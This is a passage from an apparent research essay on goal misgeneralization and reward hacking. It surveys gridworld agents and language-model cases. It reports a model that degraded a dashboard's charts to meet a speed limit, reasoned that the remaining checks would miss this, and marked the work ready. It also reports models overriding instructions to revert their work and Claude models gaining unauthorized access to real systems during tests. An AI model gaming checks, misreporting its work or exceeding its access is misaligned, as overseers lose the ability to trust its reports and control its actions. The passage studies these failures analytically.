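| Case | Did nobody arrange the tie? | Was the reward correct? | Was the behaviour competent but wrong? |
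|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Transmission | Mostly, though the designers wanted the agent to follow | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Notes to an absent reviewer | Yes | Unclear | Wrong, but trivial |
| Model trained on 80 flawed environments | No | No | Yes |
| Claude in tests with tools | Yes | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement | Yes, but the goal is vague |
| Requests in uncommon languages or the past tense | Yes | Probably | Yes, but the goal is vague |

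The agent with the most clearly correct reward acts in a simulated world, and the language models are either hard to classify or hard to credit with a particular goal. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), published in February, still explains goal misgeneralization with the agent trained to collect a coin. Its box on how misalignment arises includes no example under goal misgeneralization from the large literature on language models. The report may also have used the coin because it is easy to explain to policymakers, so the choice is only weak evidence that no equally clear natural example was available.

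### Who can check the reward

The table depends heavily on developers' accounts of their own training. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used and what safety problems arose, but don't disclose much of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. Outsiders can't easily repeat the training either, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A critic can therefore object that "the reward was correct" is usually an assumption, and that many supposed natural cases may be reward hacking.

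The objection is sound, but the same ignorance affects anyone who claims that a reward was faulty. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use the term both for exploiting a faulty reward during training and for "task gaming", in which a finished model cheats on a task. Task gaming isn't proof of a faulty reward. The post speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people, using only conversations that offer no way to cheat, could make it cheat more on other tasks. If that happened, the reward would have been correct and the cheating would be a natural case of goal misgeneralization. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

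Outsiders can learn something by experimenting on finished models. *Why do models task game* tested language models on a programming task that invited cheating. A model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and was told to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic check of speed and appearance was switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek v4 Pro met the time limit by spoiling the charts, reasoned that the remaining checks would not catch this, and marked the work as ready.

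The researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and points for partial success affected whether it cheated. This counts against the idea that its cheating was a crude habit. Other models overrode explicit instructions to revert their work, which is hard to explain as an attempt to follow instructions. After training, the researchers in effect built situations that distinguish between possible objectives, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable. Such tests help identify the behavioural objective, but they can't show what the training rewarded.

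Even full access to a model and its training data may not resolve the ambiguity. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning had led them to discount evidence that they were on the real internet. It then searched its models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the bias, but found no definitive cause. The training records contained examples of the bias, but these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it.

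Small experiments such as CoinRun have the advantage that anyone can read the reward function and check that it assigns 10 to reaching the coin. Researchers could get closer to a natural case by training a language model on ordinary data with a published reward, recording which goals are consistent with the data, and only then looking for situations where those goals would lead to different behavior.

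### When some situations do tell the goals apart

Real training data are large and messy, so a critic can also doubt that they fit different goals equally well, as CoinRun's do. Alice would sometimes have been ill or travelling and asked for a phone call instead of a restaurant booking. A system trained on thousands of people's arrangements would encounter many such requests and learn to put people's preferences ahead of booking restaurants.

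Some of the experiments support the view that ordinary training can remove the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues trained another Monster Gridworld agent in episodes of 100 steps instead of 25. It met stretches of the game with no monsters left, and in the 200-step test it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained for 200 steps. The longer episodes made training more like the test, which sensible developers try to do anyway. Nobody had to work out in advance which situations would distinguish the goal of collecting apples from the goal of collecting shields. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun.

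A few situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough, however. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, some agents still pursued the proxy when 1% of their training levels penalized it. Anthropic describes conversations without tools as the vast majority of the relevant data for Claude 4, so a small share of other material may have been present without preventing the failure. How much would have been enough is unknown, and the thresholds for small maze agents are a poor guide.

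The reward also has to favour the intended goal in these situations. A training task with a loophole separates doing the task from getting a high score, but the reward goes to the high score. A question that the evaluators get wrong separates honesty from agreement with the evaluators, but the reward goes to agreement. More data of either kind would make the problem worse.

A third difficulty is that a system's own skill can create new situations. While the Tree Gridworld agent was still bad at chopping, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. Fast chopping and sustainable chopping differed only once the agent was skilled enough to cause a shortage, and it could learn from that shortage because the trees grew back. When Shah and colleagues set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and had no chance to recover. No amount of data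 gathered while the agent was unskilled could have included that situation.
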